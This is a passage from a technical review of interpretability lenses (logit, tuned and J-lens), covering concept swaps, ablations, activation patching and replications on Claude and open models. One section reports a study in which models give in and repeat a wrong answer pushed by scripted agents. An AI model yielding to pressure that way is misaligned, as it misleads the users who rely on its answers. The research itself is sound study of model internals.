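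Their results on questions with fixed options are more convincing. They gave models exam questions with the answers A to D and sentences to label as positive or negative, with four worked examples at the start of each prompt. The valid options rose to the top of the tuned lens readout in the first half of the layers, but their order was still changing in the second half. For exam questions, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. For the sentences, "positive" led on average until the last layer. When they copied activations between the two tasks, without using the lens, they found the transition from gathering the valid options to ordering them at nearly the same layer.

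Gupta and colleagues also measured how early the model's eventual prediction ranked near the top of the readout. For a factual answer of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached that point at a later layer than the tokens after it. Words such as "the" and "of" reached it at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. The layer at which an answer becomes readable therefore depends on how easy the answer is to predict from the preceding text, so there is no single layer at which a model "knows" its answers.

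This profile is compatible with the J-lens bands. An activation halfway through the model may both contain enough information to narrow the output down to A, B, C or D and represent the subject of the question. The tuned lens is better at showing the narrowed set of outputs, and the J-lens is better at showing the subject.

The logit lens has also produced evidence of intermediate concepts. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama-2 while the model translated words between languages other than English. The English word often appeared in the middle layers, before the word in the target language. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work and describe a similar case in Claude. When they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "big". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, together with the word "Chinese".

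One interpretation is that the model works in English and translates the result. Another is that it represents a concept shared by several languages, which the lens can only display as a token. If English dominates the training text, the English token may be the closest match. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gave Qwen3.6-27B, a model from a Chinese company, an English prompt about the currency of the boot-shaped country. The Chinese token for Italy appeared at 102 combinations of layer and position, and the English word at 344, which gives some support to the second interpretation. Neither observation shows which language, if any, the model's later computation relies on.

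### How general the bands are

There is still little evidence from other models. In *J-space, open models*, Elie compares the J-lens vectors of 4,096 common tokens across the layers of open models. The CKA map for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than Claude, also has three blocks. Elie states that an AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote the article, and that the article's human author is not an expert in the field. The result is a useful lead, but it needs independent confirmation.

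The same experiments also measured how strongly a small change at one layer affects the output a given number of tokens later. In 128-token passages, a change in Qwen's middle band had 56% as much effect 96 tokens later as it had 12 tokens later. In 4,096-token passages the figure was only 26%, so the measurements in short passages overstated how long the effect lasts. The effects of early layers faded even more slowly than the middle band's. A lasting influence on the output therefore does not distinguish the middle band, even though its readouts are the most persistent in Claude.

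The upper edge also varies. In all six models that Elie tested for persistence, the influence on later tokens dropped abruptly at about 60% to 70% of depth. The article identifies this drop with the end of the middle band. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* places the band in Qwen3.6-27B between layers 24 and 48 of 64, or about L38 to L75. Its lower edge matches Claude's, but its upper edge is well below L92.

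That upper edge is less clear on individual prompts. In one of the paper's tests, Qwen was asked what the largest land animal eats, and related words were counted if they appeared in the J-lens readout but in neither the prompt nor the reply. They were absent below layer 20 and appeared 42 times in the band, but also 37 times from layer 55 upwards. On a prompt about sport, such words appeared 123 times in the band and never in the last eight layers. How far unspoken concepts persist seems to depend on the prompt.

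*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* reports that at layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B, the J-lens accounted for 6.1% of the variance in vectors that represent individual concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found 6% to 7% in Claude. However, the Llama measurement used 200 directions and the Claude measurement only 16, so the similar percentages do not imply that the two models are alike in this respect. These findings may also not hold for older, smaller models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all eleven layers tested.

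### Models that reuse their layers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times, so they can show whether the bands depend on depth alone. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes each activation through the same 48 layers four times and was trained to make a usable prediction at the end of every pass. The paper fitted a separate J-lens to each pass, with the end of that pass as the target, and found a middle band in all four. In the last pass, layers 24 to 40 averaged 22.3 concept appearances per layer on the animal prompt, compared with 16.6 elsewhere.

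In Ouro, the middle band showed different words in later passes than in the first. When the prompt asked about the currency used in the country shaped like a boot, the band showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first pass. "Italy" appeared in the second pass and remained in the third and fourth. Each pass therefore has its own middle band, instead of the model having a single band across its total depth.

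The second looped model, Huginn-0125, has no fixed band. It has two opening layers, a core of four layers that runs 16 times, and two closing layers. The paper used a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi and four lenses fitted to different targets. The lens aimed at the end of the fourth run showed "Tokyo" in runs 2 and 3, the one aimed at the eighth showed it in run 7, and the one aimed at the sixteenth showed it in runs 14 and 15. The concept was available almost throughout, but each lens showed it only shortly before its own target.

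Unequal distances between the activations and the four lens targets nearly led to a mistaken conclusion about depth, because they made the number of readable concepts seem to grow from run to run. When the paper fitted a lens to the end of every run, so that no activation was far from its target, the count rose in the first few runs, stayed between 31 and 44 through the middle of the model, and jumped to 92 at the end. In an ordinary transformer with one lens aimed near the last layer, earlier layers are also farther from the target, so readouts across layers cannot separate the effects of depth and distance.

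## What interventions show about where concepts are used

Readouts alone cannot show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 relies on the concept "spider" when it works out how many legs the animal has. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this mainly with the swap, which exchanges one concept's component in an activation for another's and lets the model continue.

### Exchanging "spider" for "ant"

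A swap uses two J-lens vectors from the same layer, here $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_t$ for "ant". It has four steps:

1. Place the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, $V = [v_s\;\; v_t]$.
2. Calculate $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ whose sum comes closest to the activation $h$.
3. Exchange the two entries, which gives $\sigma(c)$.
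4. Write the change back into the activation: $h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$.

For example, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.3, 0.4, 2)$. The second step gives $c = (3, 0.5)$, so the activation contains a lot of "spider" and a little "ant". Swapping these amounts gives 0.5 and 3, and the new activation is $(2.3, 2.4, 2)$. The third entry is still 2 because a swap only changes the activation within the plane of the two vectors. Information outside that plane, such as the fact that the question is about legs, should therefore be preserved.

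The pseudoinverse is necessary because J-lens vectors overlap. The inner product of $h$ with the "ant" vector $v_t$ is 2.3, but 1.8 of that comes from the overlap with "spider", so the inner product overstates how strongly $h$ represents "ant".

Gurnee and colleagues changed the answer to the legs prompt from "8" to "6" by making this swap at every token position. They also swapped concepts in other kinds of task. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing the concept "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

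### How often swaps succeed

On 50 questions with one unstated step, the researchers replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps might succeed only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6". Swapping "ant" for "spider" could then insert the answer directly, without the model looking up the number of legs, and should take effect at the same depth as swapping "6" for "8". Gurnee and colleagues found that in successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

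Arithmetic provides more direct evidence against this explanation. On "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favor 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favor 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The inserted number was the same both times, so the answers must differ because of what the model did with it afterwards. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently does the first addition without using the J-lens vectors for those numbers.

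A further test on Opus 4.5 used differences in average activations instead of J-lens vectors. For each intermediate result, the researchers averaged activations over many prompts with the true value and over many with an alternative value, then added the difference at a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer at around L71, changing 42 did so at around L79, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers. The J-lens had shown the three numbers reaching the top rank at these same depths.

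If many later computations use the same representation of a country, one swap should change many different facts. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representations of "France" and "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with China's each time. They then tried sixteen such relations across countries, months, animals and number words, and the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, but a doubled swap no longer just exchanges the amounts of the two concepts. In the numerical example, it would leave −2 of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant".

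At normal strength, the country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and the number-word swaps never succeeded. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was weakly present along its J-lens vector, perhaps because the model represents such concepts along another direction.

Swaps also work on open models. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the swap produced the intended answer from Qwen3.6-27B in 42% of the same 192 trials. The rate was 52% on questions with an unstated step, although the model answered only 63% of these correctly before any intervention. *JLence* reproduced the swap from France to China on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and also tested it on prompts about Germany, where it should have no effect. Qwen2.5-7B passed this check, giving Beijing a probability of only about 0.005 as Germany's capital. Gemma-2-9b-it gave Beijing 0.72, more than the 0.42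 it gave on the France prompt. Gemma's vector for "France" seems to represent something closer to "European country", even though the readout displays a single name.

### Which part of the representation matters

A J-lens vector captures only part of the model's representation of a concept. To separate that part from the rest, Gurnee and colleagues first estimated the representation of each intermediate concept without the lens. For China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made up of at most 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance.

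They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions. In a related test, the model selected an item from a category and then output its name. A swap counted as successful if the new item entered the model's top five predictions.

| What the swap exchanged | Unstated step: new answer ranked first | Naming an item: new item in top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% | 88% |
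| J-space component | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space component held fixed | 6% | 0% |

In the last row, the researchers swapped the remainder but reset the concept's J-lens coordinates to their original values at every layer. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to come from later layers using it to write the new concept into the J-space.

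The naming result is partly built into the method, because the way J-lens vectors are constructed makes them good at changing which word the model outputs. This matters less for the unstated steps, because the vector for "China" promotes the word "China" and not the answer to a question about it. Holding the J-space component fixed also keeps the original concept active there, which conflicts with the new concept in the remainder. The 6% result shows that the J-space component usually has the stronger effect in such a conflict, but not what the remainder could do in a model with no J-space component to conflict with it.

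The concept also has to reach the positions where the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to identify attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) that copy J-lens vectors especially strongly and faithfully from one position to another. Most of these heads are in the first half of the middle band. When the researchers injected concepts into the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought, it named the injected concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate to 9%, while switching off random heads at the same layers did not lower it. Switching off the top heads changed the model's ordinary next-token predictions at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

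### Concepts the model can read but does not use

In the earlier test with passages that never named their language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers about the language but not its continuation of the text. The swap also changed the word the model gave for "hello" (from "Hola" to "Bonjour") and the pre-euro currency it named (from "Peseta" to "Franc"). When the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, the model still said yes, even though the swapped component now labeled the surrounding text as French too.

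The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the passage kept its original representation of Spanish. The model could have used that representation for any of the tasks, but it evidently relied on the swapped component when it named the language or an author. This shows that the tasks use different information, but not whether that information differs in form or only in position.

The line-width test adapts a character-counting task from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The newer experiment used eleven passages and three tasks, in which the model had to continue the text, report a line's length, or give only the first letter of that number spelled out. In the first-letter task, numbers appeared in the readouts at even more positions than when the model reported the length, although it never had to output a number. Swapping the forties for the sixties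 changed the answer from "F" to "S".

The presence of a number in the J-space therefore depends on what the model has to do with it.

Smaller models do not show the same separation. In *JLence*, the swap from Spanish to French also made Gemma-2-9b continue the passage in fluent French. Qwen3.6-27B also differs from Claude in that the language's name reached its top five readout tokens whenever the task made the language relevant, but never when it was incidental. That experiment measured only readouts, so it does not show whether the model used the name.

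### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the word the model was about to output. The widest ablation reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero on the 50 questions with an unstated step. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

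The same ablation had very different effects across fourteen tasks.

| Little affected | Strongly impaired |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Questions with an unstated step |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment | Translating and summarizing |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

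On the tasks in the right-hand column, Sonnet 4.5's performance fell well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back from the text, so it relies less on keeping the result in its activations.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the two columns as automatic and flexible processing, and suggest defining an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space. Automatic tasks then survive the ablation by definition, so the informative result is which tasks these are. The columns also differ in the answers they require. On every task on the left, the answer is a fixed label, one of the options, or part of the text, whereas the tasks on the right mostly require the model to produce words it has not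 been given. Since J-lens vectors represent potential words, removing them might impair word choice as well as reasoning. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens reduces this problem but does not protect words the model plans to use later. The swaps are better evidence that the model reasons with these vectors, because they lead to a specific new answer.

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten vectors only at L38 to L54, Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in more mechanical language. Control changes of the same size had little effect. Descriptions of other people's experiences also became flatter, so the effect is not specific to how the models describe themselves.

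Results on open models are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* removed ten J-lens directions at each position in Qwen3.6-27B, and 64% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When it removed the directions of ten random tokens instead, 97% stayed correct, so the choice of directions mattered. *JLence* found no such difference in smaller models. In Gemma-2-9b-it, removing a fixed set of 40 J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. On simpler tasks, removing random directions lowered performance more, by 42.9% against 17.4%. *JLence* attributes the failure to reproduce the Claude result mainly to model size.

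A narrow ablation can also have no effect because later layers restore what it removed. For example, in Ouro-2.6B, which runs its layers four times, removing one concept's direction during the second run left all 42 previously correct answers intact, but removing ten directions in the same place left only 6 correct. The single-direction result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model does not use the J-space at that point.

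The same concept can also serve different purposes at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 63 descriptions, such as a trip involving croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the implied concept's vector at L75 to L92 made the model less likely to output the concept's name in both tasks. Removing it at L38 to L54 hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to output the name it was supposed to avoid. This suggests that the earlier layers use the concept to rule out its name and the later layers use it to produce the name.

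### Evidence that does not depend on the lens

Any errors in the J-lens affect all the swaps and ablations of its vectors. Two other experiments avoid this problem by changing a model's input or copying whole activations.

The first is the test with blended countries, where the activation moved gradually from one country to the other in early layers but switched abruptly from about layer 38 onward.

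Gurnee and colleagues used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. If $h(\alpha)$ is the activation when country A makes up a share $\alpha$ of the blend and country B the rest, its position between the two pure countries is

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\langle h(\alpha)-h(0),\; h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means country B and a value of 1 means country A.

An average of 0.5 could mean that every activation is halfway between the two countries, or that half are near each country. The researchers therefore examined individual sentences at the most ambiguous blend. In early layers, the values clustered around 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, they had separated into one group near 0 and another near 1, so in most sentences the model represented one country rather than a blend. The J-space component separated in earlier layers than the rest of the activation.

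The experiment changes the input and measures the activations, so it shows when the model settles on an interpretation but not which later computations use it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found a similarly sharp transition in Qwen3.6-27B, where $s$ went from 10% to 90% over a change in $\alpha$ of 0.10, compared with 0.55 in Ouro.

The second experiment uses activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The first prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the second was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer for the second prompt. They repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts.

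| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

An activation from the layers in the middle row carries the instruction to write Italian but not yet the concept to translate. The model therefore sets the output language at the last position before the concept reaches that position. The two stages overlap more in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B.

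The concept is available earlier at the position of the word itself. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations there, starting at any layer up to about 15 and continuing upwards, the model wrote "book" in Chinese. Starting later didn't work because the model had already copied the information it needed to the last position. The layer where a concept first matters thus depends on which position the researcher changes.

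Dumas and colleagues then tested whether the concept is independent of language. Suppose that the activation for a word is the sum of a shared concept $z_C$ and a part $z_{\ell_i}$ that belongs to the language $\ell_i$. Averaging over $k$ languages gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}.$$

Averaging the representations of prompts in different languages preserves the concept while blending the language-specific parts. The average of five prompts with different language pairs made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single prompt did, but averaging five prompts with the same language pair did not help. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B, also improved when the average covered several languages. If the concept and the language were inseparable, averaging across languages would produce a mixture that the model could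 not easily translate.

This is good evidence that the models share concepts across languages, at least when they translate single words. It does not fully settle whether they "think in English". None of the five averaged prompts contained English, but averaging would also help a model that converted every word into an English-like internal form. The swaps in Claude leave the same question open. On the Chinese prompt about the opposite of "small", replacing the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long". This shows that Claude uses the directions that the lens labels with English words, but not whether those directions represent English words or concepts shared across languages.

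### Facts stored in the weights

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes which fact the model retrieves, but it does not show which weights link ants to the number six. Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), is the best-known attempt to locate such links. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they left the model's input unchanged and recorded every activation. In the second, they added random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its recorded value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information needed for the answer.

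Restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, and most of it came from the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks store facts about the subject. They then developed a method that rewrites a single fact by changing the weights of one such block, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The method's success seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored.

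In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers where causal tracing locates it. They found almost no relationship between the strength of the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing showed little effect. The choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result for the particular fact.

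Tracing identifies activations that carry information about a fact while the model answers, whereas an edit succeeds if some block writes a new association strongly enough to override the old one. Every block adds to the same residual stream, so blocks in several layers may be able to do this. A successful edit at a layer therefore does not show that the original fact was stored there.

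## How the lenses compare on the same models

Most of the interventions on Claude used only J-lens vectors, so they do not show whether another lens would have found the same concepts. Testing this requires applying several lenses to the same activations and scoring them the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this in its appendices for the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens.

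### Three lenses on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues first listed each lens's top token at every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for six prompts. One prompt asks for a planet's color without naming the planet. The J-lens shows "color" early in the middle band, then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" at the same upper layers, but below L58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from L38 onward, and "Mars" ranks lower in some of its readouts.

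The gap between the logit lens and the J-lens depends on the prompt. On the Chinese question about the opposite of "small", the logit lens found everything the J-lens found except the word "Chinese". On a protein sequence and on a face drawn with text characters, it showed mostly noise, while the J-lens showed a coherent series of concepts. The tuned lens showed the next letter for the protein and whitespace for the face. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the token that the model is about to output.

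For a larger comparison, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that is a single token. They read one position per prompt and recorded the concept's best rank $r$ at any layer. The share of concepts with $r \le k$ is called pass@k. Plotting pass@k against $\log k$ and taking the area under the curve gives one score per lens. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, each concept contributes approximately

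$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}.$$

With $K = 100$, for example, a concept contributes 1 if it reaches first place, 0.5 if it reaches tenth, and 0 if it reaches only hundredth.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and unnamed associations, and substantial on misspelled words, rhymes, arithmetic and prompts in several languages. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets the researchers read the lenses at a period or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept, so a lens that tends to show the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

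Because this score uses only the best layer, a lens doesn't score higher for showing a concept early. That may be why the lead on multi-hop questions was modest, since the logit lens also shows "Mars", but over fewer layers.

On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Some of this difference is expected from how J-lens vectors are constructed. Swaps are a stricter test, and swaps along J-lens directions produced the intended answer substantially more often than swaps along either of the other lenses' directions, in all three sizes of Claude.

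Finally, Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses with each other on ordinary text. They measured how often the lenses' top tokens matched and the average cosine between two lenses' vectors for the same token. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Depth | J-lens and logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to L33 | Vectors nearly at right angles; top tokens almost never agree | Vectors close to the logit lens's (cosine about 0.9), but different top tokens |
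| About L38 to L58 | Cosine climbs from near 0 to about 0.7; top tokens still rarely agree | Top tokens agree with neither |
| About L62 to L92 | Readouts converge steadily | Readouts still differ from both |
| Last few layers | Almost identical | Almost identical to both |

Similar vectors can still produce different readouts. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so they can easily rank different words first. In the lowest layers, the disagreement between the tuned lens and the logit lens comes almost entirely from the tuned lens's constant term, which the cosine does not include.

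### The failed replication on GPT-2

The J-lens did worst on one measure, how closely a lens's output matches the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens came closest at every depth of Claude, and the logit lens came closer than the J-lens through most of the network. The J-lens also did worse in an independent attempt to reproduce its advantage on GPT-2, and that attempt relied mainly on a similar measure.

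The replication measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would output next, using 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all eleven layers below the last. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers and fell to between 5 and 38 only in the last two. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, with a median rank of 220 against 221.

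A coding error is unlikely to be the explanation, because replacing the Jacobian with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of actual perturbations to within about one part in a million. Using more data made almost no difference. The first fit used only 30 sequences, compared with 1,000 in the original, but in a second fit with 150 sequences the J-lens's median rank was still 11,184 at the lowest layer and 405 at the ninth.

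Leaving early positions out of the fit did improve the J-lens on GPT-2 small, though it still lost at every layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference implementation leaves out the first 16 positions of each passage because the model processes them unusually. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median ranks in early layers averaged 8,320 when the fit included every position, 1,937 when it left out 16, and 408 when it left out 32. On Claude, leaving out early positions made no meaningful difference.

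A lens can score well on this measure by always ranking common tokens highly, whatever the activation contains, because the next token is often a common one. The replication also tested a version of the J-lens that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix. This version won at seven of eleven layers, but it gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces.

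### Is next-token rank the wrong score?

Gurnee and colleagues did not design the J-lens to anticipate the output, so they call its poor match to the output "a feature rather than a defect". Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish it from the two lenses that mainly estimate the next token. If a lens shows "spider" where the model is about to output "8", that counts as a failure on a next-token score. In Claude, the J-lens was worst at matching the next token but best at finding intermediate concepts, so the main GPT-2 result is weak evidence about whether the J-lens finds such concepts in GPT-2.

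This reply does not explain the results on the replication's second measure, the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. Although the J-lens takes later positions into account, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small it gave the actual tokens a log-probability about 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, which means a probability lower by a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000. In GPT-2 medium, the gap widened from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the farthest. These figures are a good reason not to use the J-lens to forecast text, but they are weaker evidence about how well it reads concepts, since the next five tokens of a passage are mostly ordinary connecting words.

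A better way to test the reply is to score both lenses on known intermediate concepts in open models. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five tasks: misspelled words, prompts in several languages, multi-hop questions, arithmetic, and prompts that give the model a second task to do silently. They checked whether the concept was in the top ten at each layer and averaged the results over layers. The table gives the results in percent.

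| Model | Logit lens, all five tasks | J-lens, all five tasks | Logit lens, multi-hop | J-lens, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2 | **23.2** | 11.3 | **24.5** |
| Qwen3.5-27B | **21.6** | 20.9 | 14.0 | **30.9** |
| Qwen3-4B | **13.8** | 9.4 | 7.8 | **11.5** |
| Gemma 3 12B | **23.0** | 18.5 | 14.2 | **20.1** |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.3 | **19.2** | 5.5 | **18.4** |

The J-lens scores higher than the logit lens on multi-hop questions in all five models, and more than three times as high in OLMo. Its average across all five tasks is higher in only two of the models. Across the 25 combinations of model and task, each lens leads in twelve and they tie in one. The logit lens is usually better on arithmetic, most clearly in Qwen3.5-27B, where it scores 34.1 and the J-lens scores 12.1.

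The reply is correct about the score, but that doesn't establish that the J-lens is better in general. The scoring method doesn't easily explain the difference from the Claude results, because averaging over layers favors a lens that reads concepts early, which should have helped the J-lens. The models themselves probably differ, and the quality of the fitted lenses may differ too.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues left out the tuned lens, partly because of its poor results on Claude, and the GPT-2 replication left it out too. The evidence that the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer therefore comes mainly from Claude, although the lens's training objective gives an independent reason to expect this.

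### How the lead varies between models

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) compares the J-lens and the logit lens on four open models, with the layers and hypotheses for each model fixed before its test data was collected. The test uses two-step facts, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model first answers alone. Three scripted agents then all give the same wrong answer, for example Rome, and the model answers again. The score is the rate at which the unstated concept, here Spain, appears among a lens's top 100 tokens at the position where the second answer begins, minus the rate for an unrelated entity of the same kind. A score of 0 means that the lens finds the concept no more often than the unrelated entity.

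The table shows the scores for cases where the model gave in and repeated the wrong answer. The last column describes what happened to the J-lens's lead when the researchers compared the ranks directly, without a cutoff at 100.

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens lead without the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | Remains |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | Disappears |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 | Reverses slightly |
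| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.00 | Remains |

A rank cutoff can exaggerate the difference between lenses. With a cutoff of 100, a lens that ranks Spain 90th gets full credit, while one that ranks it 110th gets none. In Gemma, raising the cutoff to 500 reduced the J-lens's lead over the logit lens from 0.19 to 0.07. The logit lens had also ranked the concept above the unrelated entity, but mostly outside the top 100.

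The choice of layers also affects the comparison. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the J-lens had outscored the logit lens on a separate set of practice questions, so the test could only show whether it still did so when the model gave in. At layer 62 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers, the J-lens score rose to 0.73, but its lead shrank to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. They chose Gemma's layers without looking at the logit lens, and at those layers the two lenses scored almost the same when the model kept its answer (0.61 and 0.54).

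The readouts by depth explain much of this pattern. In both Qwen models, the J-lens shows the concept many layers before the logit lens does. In Gemma, both lenses show it only near the output, where they are nearly the same lens. Llama lies in between, and its results depend heavily on the prompt. When the scripted agents agreed with the model, the J-lens scored 0.52 and the logit lens 0.07. When they disagreed and the model gave in, neither lens showed much. But when Ni and Zou also hid the model's first answer from it, the J-lens scored 0.25 in cases where the model gave in, 0.21 higher than the logit lens.

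A poorly matched lens can also change the result. Gemma scored 0.24 with a J-lens fitted on the same instruction-tuned model, but only 0.11 with a lens fitted on the base model. For Qwen3.5-4B, by contrast, fitting the lens on different text changed the scores by about 0.02 or less.

### Where each lens finds a topic

Lenses can also disagree about which token positions matter. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, had two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, find their way through small grids while writing out their reasoning. They collected several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and "vertical", into a set $V$. The loudness of this topic at an activation $h$ is the log of the total probability that a lens gives to the set:

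$$\log \sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{Lens}(h)_v.$$

Loudness was computed with both lenses at the same layer for two topics, direction and the layout of the grid. Across token positions, the rank correlation between the two lenses' scores was only 0.32 to 0.60, so the lenses pick out different positions where the model is processing the topic.

Dimofte and colleagues tested which choice was better by training probes to predict the move the model would make if it had to stop reasoning at that point. They then tested the probes at the loudest positions under each lens. The accuracies below are for small neural-network probes trained on random positions, so the training data favored neither lens. Chance is 0.25.

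| Test positions | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest by J-lens | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Loudest by logit lens | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The loudest positions are often direction words themselves, where the result would be trivial. With these words and the two tokens on either side of each removed, accuracy in GPT-OSS still rose with J-lens loudness but no longer with logit lens loudness. Many of the remaining loud positions were coordinates and arrows that the model wrote while tracing a path.

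The setup somewhat favored the J-lens, because the researchers used the layer where J-lens loudness peaked for both lenses and fitted the J-lens on text from the same grid task. For grid layout, the logit lens gave better positions in GPT-OSS, but the probes for that topic worked so badly that the difference means little.

In the same study, the J-lens showed that the model was working on a direction but rarely which one, so a topical readout may reveal little about the specific answer. When the researchers used the lens's highest-ranked direction word to choose among the four moves, its accuracy was 0.27 in GPT-OSS and 0.33 in Qwen at the layers they had selected. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS, the lens chose "DOWN" at 73% to 88% of positions. Probes could recover the right direction, so the activations did contain it.

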